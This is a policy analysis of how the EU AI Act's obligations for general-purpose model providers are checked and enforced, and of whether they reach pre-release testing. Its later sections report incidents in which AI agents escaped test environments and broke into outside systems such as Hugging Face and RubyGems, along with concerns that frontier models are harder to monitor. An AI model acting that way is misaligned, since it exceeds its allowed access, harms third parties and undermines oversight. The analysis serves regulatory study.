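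Outsiders usually can't tell whether a model with a new name comes from an old training run. Some of the 46 models for which the AI Accountability Lab found no training summary may fall into this category, though the Lab's analysis doesn't establish this. A developer that relies on the grace period in this way would break no law, but competitors couldn't distinguish it from one that ignores the law.

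The advantage of the grace period is shrinking, because a model trained in early 2025 is a poor starting point for competing with the models of late 2026. Established developers on every side have older models that the grace period covers, which favours them over newcomers, whose first model has to comply from the start. Under the guidelines, companies that had no systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025 are to receive special consideration, which partly compensates for this disadvantage.

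The Commission does not expect developers to retrain old models in 2027 if that is impossible or if they no longer have the records. They must use their copyright policy and training summary to disclose and justify the gaps.

### Launching late in Europe, or not at all

Several companies have kept AI products out of Europe for a time. The table gives well-documented cases, with the reason each company gave.

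| Product | First available elsewhere | In the EU | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Consultation with regulators, after privacy questions from the Irish data protection authority |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | A request from the same authority to delay training on Europeans' posts |
| Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Licence excludes EU residents and companies | Unpredictable European regulation |
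| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law |
| Meta's Muse agent | September 2026 | December 2026 | None reported |

None of these reasons is the AI Act. Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Axios reported that the problem was complying with the GDPR when training on European users' data. The first four products also reached other markets before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. A company may have been anticipating those duties, but privacy and competition law explain these decisions well enough.

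Muse, a personal agent that can browse the web, manage email and make bookings, runs on Meta's Muse Spark model. According to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026), it launched in the United States on 8 September, then in Canada, in the United Kingdom in November, and finally in the EU. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the European launch on 7 December, 90 days after the American one. iTouch.hu notes that Meta is under regulatory scrutiny in Europe but doesn't attribute the delay to any particular law.

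The AI Act probably doesn't explain most of that delay. Users in Britain, where the Act does not apply, also waited about two months. A version of the underlying model was already in the EU, because the Dutch company Nebius had been serving Muse Spark Open since October. Meta had apparently accepted its duties for the Muse Spark model before it offered Europeans the agent.

Access to a model can also end because of another country's law. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026) recounts that the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, and that Fable 5 briefly went offline worldwide. European customers lost access even though Anthropic had signed all three chapters of the Code.

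Leaving Europe would cost a large developer far more than complying. Delaying a single new product costs only what it would have earned there, which can be very little in its first months. Launching late is therefore a more realistic way to avoid the obligations than withdrawing, but it works only temporarily. The developer can sell elsewhere in the meantime, but it still has to produce the required evidence before it enters Europe.

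A developer of an open-weight model can try to exclude the EU through its licence. Under the guidelines, a developer that rules out distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way" is no longer the responsible provider. If a company builds the model into a European product anyway, that company becomes the provider instead. Meta's licences for the Llama 3.2 vision models and for Llama 4 probably don't meet this condition, because they grant no rights to people and companies based in the EU but still allow Europeans to use finished products that contain the models.

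This exit works badly as a safety measure because a licence term doesn't stop anyone from downloading the model. But the exit does shift legal responsibility, possibly to a small European company that has no means to test a frontier model.

### Chinese open-weight developers

When Moonshot, Alibaba or DeepSeek uploads a model for public download, it generally places that model on the EU market. The European Commission lists uploading to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market, and a free model counts if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity. The provider is the developer, not the company that runs the repository. A Chinese laboratory can therefore acquire duties in the EU by publishing a model on an American website, even if it has no customers in Europe.

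Article 55 adds duties only for developers whose models are in the systemic-risk tier. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 each used about a third of the threshold for training compute, so they would be outside the tier unless the Commission designated them. Newer Chinese models are probably larger, but the threshold leaves considerable room. A model with 50 billion active parameters could train on 33 trillion tokens before crossing it.

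Four of these companies, including DeepSeek, have publicly begun to comply by publishing training summaries. This looks like a change of position for DeepSeek. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority blocked its chatbot after the company told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

The summaries are also a sensible place to look for a developer's authorised representative, since xAI names one in its summary. The AI Accountability Lab lists no summary for Alibaba, Baidu or Moonshot. These companies need a representative unless all their models in Europe qualify for the open-source exemption, but a European customer has no easy way to check whether they have appointed one.

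According to Huxiu, Chinese developers that accept European rules to win customers could provoke Chinese limits on sending their most advanced weights abroad, while those that hold back face higher compliance costs in Europe and lose influence over its rules. The article's main evidence of reluctance comes from a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. About 190 organisations, including Meta, had signed that code by August 2026, but Lenovo was the only Chinese signatory the article named.

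### What can the EU do to a provider with nothing in Europe?

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a provider's model and restrict access to it, as well as fine the provider. The Commission can also demand information and order the model withdrawn. A developer with no European office, staff or bank account can ignore these demands and probably the fine too. Even a developer that obeyed an order to withdraw an open-weight model could remove only its own copy.

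One of these powers, the power to evaluate models, works unusually well on open-weight models, though. The Commission needs the developer to provide access to a closed model, but it can download an open-weight model, remove the safeguards and test it without them. An uncooperative developer's open-weight model may therefore be easier to test than a cooperative developer's closed one. The tests would still come after release, and they would reveal little about how the model was trained or the developer's plans.

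The Chinese developers also differ in how much they have to lose. ByteDance owns TikTok, which the Irish data protection authority fined €530 million in 2025. Alibaba sells cloud services in Europe, and Huxiu reports that Siemens has expanded its work with the cloud business to build Alibaba's Qwen models into industrial software. The EU has leverage over both companies, but much less over a laboratory that mainly publishes weights.

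European companies that host or use these models could also put pressure on providers, but the Act makes limited use of this. The duties for general-purpose models fall on providers, so a bank that runs DeepSeek on its own servers breaks none of them, even if DeepSeek has filed nothing. A company that builds a model into its product has the right to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. It also has a reason to insist on documentation, which it may need to meet its own duties.

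App stores and repositories are more promising. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because the app sent users' data to China. A regulator could try the same with a model whose provider ignores the AI Act, although it is unclear whether the model file would count as illegal content. Success would mainly affect casual users, because somebody who wants the weights for a cyberattack can get them from a repository outside Europe.

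European governments may not want to press very hard. *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that officials worry companies are taking on serious risks without realising it, including through open-source software that relies on Chinese models. But companies have strong reasons to use Chinese models. Huxiu reports that running costs fell by about 95 percent at Lindy, which moved from Claude to DeepSeek-V4, and by about 92 percent at the Estonian company Floxy. After the June export controls, a model on a company's own servers also looked safer than one that a foreign government could switch off. Alibaba's chairman has told a European audience that open source is Europe's only route to independence.

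### How much does a floor lose?

Which models can stay outside the obligations depends heavily on how far the best open-weight models are behind the leading models. The gap seems to be months, not years. In September 2026, Wang called Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of any current Chinese model, according to The Next Web. Six weeks later, Meta published the weights of the version just before it. Meta calls that model the most capable *US* open-weight model, which may imply that a Chinese one is better. Meta has an interest in these comparisons, and The Next Web warns that they are hard to check, but they place open-weight models only a release or two behind the leaders.

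Competition undermines the floor less than this might suggest. A customer who saves 95 percent by switching to DeepSeek would switch whether or not DeepSeek had to pay for safety tests. Even The Future Society's highest estimate of compliance costs is far too small to explain the price difference, so exempting OpenAI or Google from the Act would hardly help them win that customer back. Delay matters more than these costs, because a developer with a lead of only a few months loses a sizeable part of it by waiting a month for an external evaluation.

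The loss is much greater for misuse. Suppose a closed developer finds in January that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and adds strong safeguards. If an open-weight model with the same ability appears in July and nobody has to test it, criminals get the ability without the safeguards. The floor has then delayed their access by six months, which has little value unless governments use the January finding to prepare, for example by tightening controls on synthetic DNA.

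For loss of control, by contrast, the closed developers that lead the field matter most if the danger comes mainly from the most capable systems. Nearly all of those developers outside China have signed the safety chapter or are within the EU's reach.

Open-weight models outside the obligations can also reduce what signatories have to do, because the Code waives its security commitment for models less capable than one that anybody can download. Each time a stronger open-weight model appears, from Meta or from a Chinese laboratory, more of the signatories' models qualify for the waiver, and their developers no longer have to protect them against theft.

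## How are the obligations checked and enforced?

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, checks whether providers meet their obligations, and the Commission takes the formal decisions. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. By 6 December it had publicly used only the power to demand information and had announced no formal proceedings or fines.

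### From dialogue to fine

If the AI Office suspected that a developer's cyberattack tests were too weak to show what its model can do, it would normally begin with a "technical compliance dialogue", an informal exchange about how the developer assesses and reduces risk. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The Office held such dialogues for a year before it had any formal powers, and planned to continue them after August.

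If the developer's explanations don't settle the matter, the Commission can request documentation and other information from the developer under Article 91 of the AI Act. According to Euractiv, the Commission sends a second request if the developer doesn't answer the first, and not answering the second can lead to a fine. EU competition law similarly has a "simple" request and a binding one. Wilson Sonsini notes that an inaccurate answer may also trigger enforcement action.

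Article 92 lets the Commission run its own tests on the model. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), it can do this when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or when the Act's Scientific Panel issues a formal alert about systemic risks. In the example, the Commission's testers could repeat the cyberattack tests with more effort and compare their results with the developer's.

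Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to meet its obligations or add safeguards. In the most serious cases, it can make the developer restrict access to the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The AI Office may first hold another dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments, such as repeating its tests with an outside evaluator. The Commission can make these commitments binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can settle a case without a formal finding that it broke the rules.

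Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for breaching the obligations themselves, and also for ignoring a request, refusing access to a model or failing to carry out a required measure. (Christoph gives a lower maximum for ignored requests and refused access, but Article 101 has only one.)

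The Commission can act faster than this sequence suggests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules and has been in force since 10 August, allows it to use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests, it can also order interim measures at that stage, including keeping a model off the market. For these measures, it needs only a "prima facie" finding, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement on first examination. Such measures are probably the quickest way to stop a dangerous model, but the Commission could not use them if the model's developer appeared to have followed every rule.

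### Testing a model without relying on its developer

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission's testers can get much deeper access than a customer has. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, they can ask for access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. They can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it, and for every level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission sets a deadline and can specify a minimum speed, so a developer can't satisfy the request with a connection too slow for serious testing.

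The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging of the testers' activity. Otherwise the developer could read the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It normally chooses them through an open call, from which it may build a standing list, but it can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. To judge whether experts are independent, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as their contracts with the developer or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

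This is a stronger check than the external evaluation required by the Code, which normally lets the developer choose the evaluator. But the 12-month rule could make suitable experts hard to find. People often learn to test frontier models by working with the companies that build them, and Christoph describes the pool of qualified evaluators as thin. The regulation requires the Commission to consider such contracts but doesn't ban experts who have them, which allows a sensible compromise but could also lead to disputes.

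### The developer's right to reply

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes with supporting evidence. The developer can ask for more time if it gives good reasons.

Once the developer has the preliminary findings, it may also see the documents they mention from the Commission's file, with other parties' business secrets removed. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the full documents, and they may not share the contents with the developer. This restriction matters when the file contains evidence from a rival or from a company that builds on the developer's model. Such a company would be less willing to complain if its supplier could obtain its confidential documents.

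The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day the infringement ends. Each request for information, request for model access or similar step restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. If an infringement ended on 1 October 2026, for example, the Commission would have until October 2031 to fine the developer. A request for information in September 2030 would extend that to September 2035.

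These periods protect the Commission against developers that delay. The regulation sets no shorter deadline for the Commission to finish a case, so a developer that follows the rules has no assurance of a quick decision against a competitor that breaks them.

### How large would a fine be?

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has an annual turnover of more than €300 billion, so its maximum fine is more than €9 billion, as Christoph also calculates.

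For any company with turnover below €500 million, 3 percent of turnover is less than €15 million, so the maximum fine is the fixed amount. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported revenue of about $30 million for 2024 when it listed its shares in Hong Kong. Three percent of that is less than $1 million, but its maximum fine would be €15 million, more than half of its revenue for the year. If the Commission could collect it, the maximum fine would be far heavier for MiniMax, relative to its size, than for a company with turnover above €500 million.

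Suppose that Google could save €100 million by skipping assurance work. This would pay only if the chance of a €9 billion fine, the maximum under the AI Act, was below about 1 percent. But the Commission rarely comes close to the maximum. In July 2026 it announced a fine of €890 million against Google under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of turnover. That was less than 3 percent of the maximum, which would have been more than €30 billion. The same proportion of the AI Act's maximum would be €267 million, and skipping the work would then pay if the chance of the fine was below about 37 percent.

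A fine could also take years. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission directly supervises the largest online platforms. Christoph notes that these platforms' duties began in August 2023 and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but that none of its early proceedings led to a fine in the first year. The first fine, €120 million against X, came in December 2025, about two years after the proceedings began. At that pace, proceedings opened against an AI developer in January 2027 would lead to a fine in early 2029, when the model would be long out of date.

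So for large developers, the law meets the fourth condition for an assurance floor, which is that the sanction costs more than compliance. Whether this holds in practice depends on the size of the fines the Commission imposes and how likely developers think fines are. An order to withdraw a model could take effect sooner than a fine, which makes it the more serious threat when developers are competing closely.

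### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports that they bore the title "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv what the safety questions covered:

- how developers secure their models and physical infrastructure, above all against theft by people or by AI;
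- how much access they give external evaluators;
- how they take account of safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Article 55 does not explicitly require external evaluation, though the Code does. The question about evaluators indicates that the AI Office considers the subject relevant to compliance with the Act, but not that it would treat the absence of an external evaluator as an infringement.

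The Commission also questioned developers about copyright. Virkkunen said it had contacted those that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright, and Euractiv puts their number at more than 30. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, but does not separate safety requests from copyright requests. The number that had to answer safety questions could therefore be much smaller.

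By the autumn, attention had moved to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, 2026) reported on 31 July that Commission officials were already talking to both companies. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

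On 9 October dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. The AI Office had found the documents they provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' reporting. Uuk reports that in November the Commission requested further information, asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

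On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's sources said the investigations could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent both companies requests for information and was assessing their replies.

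The table separates what the Commission has confirmed from what rests on press reports alone.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Some developers of the most advanced models received requests in August | Confirmed by Virkkunen |
| OpenAI and Anthropic received requests and replied | Confirmed by a Commission spokesperson |
| The two companies' voluntary documents were insufficient | Euronews |
| Formal proceedings against both companies are in preparation | Bloomberg, citing unnamed people |
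| Google, Meta or Mistral received a request in August | Not established: Euractiv asked them and had no immediate reply |

The Commission has confirmed two recipients of its formal questions. Both have signed all three chapters of the Code, so signing did not exempt them from questioning. Nobody outside the Commission can yet tell whether non-signatories such as Meta have received more questions than signatories, as the Commission said they might.

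### Requests are not proceedings

Several outlets have used stronger words for these requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) both described the EU as "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic. This is defensible, because the implementing regulation mentions investigations before proceedings open. The headline of *More than 30 AI companies were covered* refers to the Commission's "first inspections", which is misleading because in an inspection officials would examine the model or the company themselves. The same article quotes Regnier as explaining that the Commission had only requested information at this stage.

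The Commission opens proceedings with a view to a possible fine. If it finds no grounds for one, it must close the proceedings by a formal decision. It can reopen them later if, for example, the developer gave misleading information or the model's systemic risks change significantly. A request for information does not commit the Commission to any of these steps. The Commission can read the answers and do nothing further, and the public might never find out why.

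### Does the AI Office have enough people?

Published figures for the AI Office's staff differ slightly. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported in July 2026 that the unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people. Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, cites a Commission official who put the AI safety team at 38 and the regulation and compliance team at 34, out of a total of 145. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen told the European Parliament the safety unit had more than 40 of the Office's 140 or so staff, most of them with technical backgrounds. The figures of 36, 38 and more than 40 probably describe the same unit at different times.

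With 38 people, the safety team would have about 2.5 to 7.6 for each of the 5 to 15 providers the Code's drafters expected in the systemic-risk tier. The team has to read Model Reports, follow incidents, hold dialogues and prepare evaluations across four very different types of risk. That seems like enough people to ask good questions and notice gaps in the answers, but not to repeat a large developer's tests on every new model.

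The Office may get 38 more staff. Soares explains that the Commission had proposed these posts and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget, although Fortune (2026) wrote as if the expansion was already under way. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks.

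The Scientific Panel adds expertise that the Office could not easily hire. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the Panel's 60 members for two-year terms. They advise on systemic risks, evaluation methods and which models belong in the upper tier. The Commission can also appoint them directly to evaluate a model. But the Panel is an advisory body, and its members do not replace full-time staff. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, supports the Office's testing work as Lead Scientific Adviser.

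The European Commission has set up a secure channel for whistleblowers to report problems to the Office, and another for companies that build on general-purpose models. Such channels are very useful to a small regulator, since one employee who knows that a developer left a bad result out of its Model Report could save months of testing. The Commission can also interview a developer's staff during an investigation, Fortune reports.

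The Commission's technical capacity to evaluate models is harder to judge. Before August, the AI Office and its external evaluators had trouble getting access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web. Anthropic did offer access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which supports the Commission. The Commission can now compel access, but it also needs good tests, secure facilities and substantial computing power. It could avoid some of that expense by testing a model on the developer's own hardware, which the implementing regulation allows. The Commission said in December that it had so far sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information, so it had apparently not yet used its power to evaluate either company's models.

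### What did the AI Omnibus change?

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act. The main delay is for high-risk AI systems. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for certain high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, which were 16 and 12 months earlier.

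Providers of general-purpose models got no such delay, although Mistral and others had asked for one, and the Commission's powers over these providers began on the planned date. The Omnibus therefore shows that the EU will postpone AI rules under pressure, but the EU has not postponed the rules on which an assurance floor depends.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office more work. As Christoph describes the proposal, the Office would become the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and of systems built into very large online platforms. The Commission's August announcement confirms that the Office enforces the Act's transparency rules and prohibitions for both groups. The Office can now see more of what each large developer does, but the same staff must also check matters such as the labelling of deepfakes.

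Delays in the member states matter less for general-purpose models, because the Commission can act without national authorities. 高 (2026) notes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March only eight member states had told the Commission about their single point of contact for supervising AI, a step due in August 2025. Such delays could seriously weaken the rules for high-risk systems, because national authorities mostly enforce them.

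### Will the Commission use its powers against American companies?

Most developers of the most advanced models are American, and the US government objects to European digital rules. After the Commission announced its €890 million fine against Google, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". A fine against OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke a similar reaction, and European exporters that have nothing to do with AI might bear the cost.

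US trade pressure gives the Commission a reason to hesitate that is unrelated to the evidence in a case. If American developers expect it to hesitate, they will assume a fine is less likely. European and Chinese developers can't count on the same protection, so the pressure could also make the obligations less uniform.

The Commission has shown some signs of resolve. It announced the Google fine despite years of American complaints, and it sent its first requests under the AI Act three weeks after its powers began, in August, when Brussels is usually quiet. Uuk summarises a *Financial Times* report that the EU is renewing its push for a global agreement on AI, in the hope that the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections has weakened Trump. But he remains president, and trade policy depends heavily on the White House. The EU could also pursue new global rules without the Commission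 enforcing the existing ones.

Before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups wrote a letter urging it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident. Four months in, its record is mixed. It sent the August requests without waiting for proof of an infringement, but it has most closely scrutinised two companies whose failures were already in the news.

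### Is cooperation enough?

One argument for cooperative supervision is that a developer knows far more about its model than the AI Office does. In an informal dialogue, engineers can explain which tests failed and what still worries them. Once a fine is possible, lawyers will check every sentence and the company will tend to answer only what the Commission asked. With about 40 safety staff, the Office depends heavily on developers telling it where to look. Methods for testing frontier models also change quickly, so a dialogue may improve a developer's tests sooner than a legal dispute over whether last year's tests were "adequate" would.

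Commitments under Article 93 could combine some advantages of both approaches. A developer could make a binding commitment within weeks to add an external evaluation, whereas proving an infringement might take years and change nothing in the meantime.

The case against relying on dialogue is that a developer loses little by waiting until somebody asks. Suppose that skipping assurance work saves a developer €100 million a year, and that the AI Office notices after six months and persuades the developer to start. If there is no fine, the developer ends up €50 million better off than a rival that did the work from the beginning, and it may also have released a model earlier. A fine of just over €50 million would remove the financial gain if it were certain to be imposed. If the Commission imposed fines in only one such case in ten, each fine would have to exceed €500 million.

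Competitors also can't see what the AI Office accepts in a dialogue. A formal decision can show the rest of the industry what the Commission considers inadequate, if the Commission publishes its reasoning.

The evidence so far suggests that cooperation needs formal powers behind it. Before August, the AI Office struggled to get access to some frontier models, and some developers did not answer its informal questions about copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily provided documents, but by Euronews' account these were not sufficient. Both companies then replied to formal requests. Those replies may not have been complete, and successful informal exchanges would probably never make the news. Still, a developer has more reason to be open if it believes that silence will lead to formal action.

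An open letter from The Future Society and two other organisations asks the Commission to follow its requests for information with the rest of its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The Commission needs to show that bad answers have consequences, but using every power in every case would go too far, since good answers should be able to end an inquiry.

The OpenAI and Anthropic cases may be a poor test of the Commission's willingness to enforce the Act, because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what happened. If the Commission doesn't open proceedings, the reason may be legal doubt rather than unwillingness. The copyright requests are less dramatic but could be a better test. If companies that ignored the informal questions also ignore the formal requests and face no consequences, other developers will have good reason to think they can do the same.

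## Do the obligations cover what a model does before release?

Lawyers disagree about the OpenAI and Anthropic cases because the agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The AI Act's duties depend on a company placing a model on the EU market, so they may not yet apply when a risk arises inside the laboratory.

Assurance obligations that start at release would miss accidents during earlier testing, which could be a large gap. A developer's most capable model is often one it hasn't released yet, and it may run that model with fewer safeguards than customers will get. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI ran the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in with the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity switched off.

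### The case that testing is outside the Act

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they reach the market or enter service. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market from its definition of a general-purpose model. On this reading, providers' duties don't apply to a new model until its release, however dangerous the tests are.

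Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) also quotes him as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape from a test as putting an agent into service. The Act's wording supports him, because it defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A developer doesn't supply an agent to a company whose servers the agent breaks into.

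Article 2(8) makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act still covers. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather data. The escaped agent fits this exception poorly, even though it was acting in the real world, because OpenAI did not choose Hugging Face as a test site.

The exclusion also has a sensible purpose. Developers find dangerous abilities by trying to bring them out. If every such experiment created legal duties, some developers might experiment less, and everyone would have weaker evidence about the finished model.

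### The case that the Act covers a model's whole life

Several parts of the Act make little sense if the duties begin only at release:

- The two-week deadline in Article 52 for notifying the Commission often starts during training.
- The systemic risks that a provider must assess under Article 55 include those from a model's development.
- Recital 97 states that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations.
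- Recital 115 expects a provider to report a serious incident that the "development or use" of such a model causes.

Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. They guide its interpretation but cannot override its articles, so the last two points carry less weight than the first two.

The Code's safety chapter also calls for appropriate measures along the entire model lifecycle, including development before a model reaches the market. The European Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. But neither the Code nor the Commission can extend the Act. If Article 2(8) excludes a test, a developer that broke a Code commitment during that test would not have broken the law, and the Commission could not fine it.

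The best argument for this reading is that EU courts try to give every rule a practical effect. If a provider had to consider the risks of development only once development was over, the word "development" in Article 55 would have very little effect. Scannell's side reasonably answers that the word still matters at release. For example, a developer might have to show that nobody tampered with the training data. Companies also continue development after release, when they improve models already on sale.

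### Which model was it?

For many tests, the dispute may not arise. Article 2(8) excludes only work done before a model reaches the market, and the Commission treats later versions from the same initial training run as the same model. The exclusion therefore would not apply when a developer tests a new version of a model already on the European market.

A shared training run could decide the Hugging Face case. Arnold and Llerena report that the agents used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released. The lawyers who contest the Commission's power argue that the models were not yet on the EU market. That argument would be much weaker if either model shared its initial training run with one that Europeans could already use. The exclusion for unreleased models protects developers most when they test a model from a completely new training run, which is also when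 they know least about what the model can do.

### Purely internal use

A developer may also use an unreleased model inside the company, for instance in its own research. Recital 97 exempts a developer's use of its own model for "purely internal processes" if these are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, internal use that fails either condition can count as placing the model on the market.

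Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to write most of the code for a chatbot it sells in Europe. The Commission could argue that the model is essential to the service. A developer that uses the same model only to design its successor has a better claim to the exemption, although this may be the riskier use. The recital's next sentence, that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations, suggests that the exemption was not meant to cover them. But no article repeats that sentence, and the research exclusion in Article 2(8) has no exception for systemic-risk models.

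### The Commission's middle position

In October a Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," a narrower position than the one Soares had received. The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

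The two statements are compatible if the Commission believes that developers have duties during testing but that it will enforce them only when something escapes the testing environment. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it is legally vulnerable because the Act's duties depend on supplying a model to the market, which is different from having an impact on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the Office can use its powers before a model is released.

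The readings differ most in when the AI Office would learn of an accident. Suppose a signatory's new model crosses the compute threshold on 1 March and is due for release on 1 September. On 1 June the signatory learns that the model has escaped from a test and seriously breached another company's systems. The table assumes that any incident report meets the Code's five-day deadline for such breaches and that, where no report is due, the signatory describes the accident in its Model Report.

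| When the duties apply | The developer releases the model | The developer abandons the model |
|---|---|---|
| From training onwards | 6 June | 6 June |
| Once an escape affects the EU market | 6 June if it did, otherwise 1 September | 6 June if it did, otherwise never |
| From release | 1 September | Never |

For a wholly new model, Scannell's reading seems to fit the articles better, while the Commission's fits the purpose of the upper tier better. The Court of Justice could accept either. For a new version of a released model, the Commission has a much stronger case.

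### Three incidents in 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents left an internal test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI also notified the AI Office, but doesn't give the date. The Code would have required a first report by 26 July at the latest. The Commission was talking to OpenAI by the end of July and later sent formal requests for information.

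Anthropic publicly disclosed on 31 July that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). It also voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it is not clear whether these included a formal incident report. As with OpenAI, the Commission followed up with talks, a formal request and, in November, further questions.

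In the third case, OpenAI's agents left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers disclosed this on 11 September and alleged that the agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. OpenAI also had not reported another incident, in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

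The Commission had warned developers earlier in September to take incident reporting seriously. After the RubyGems disclosure, it asked OpenAI and other leading developers what changes they planned to how they align and control models. On 16 September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. Two days later, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. By then, three signatories had reported such break-ins.

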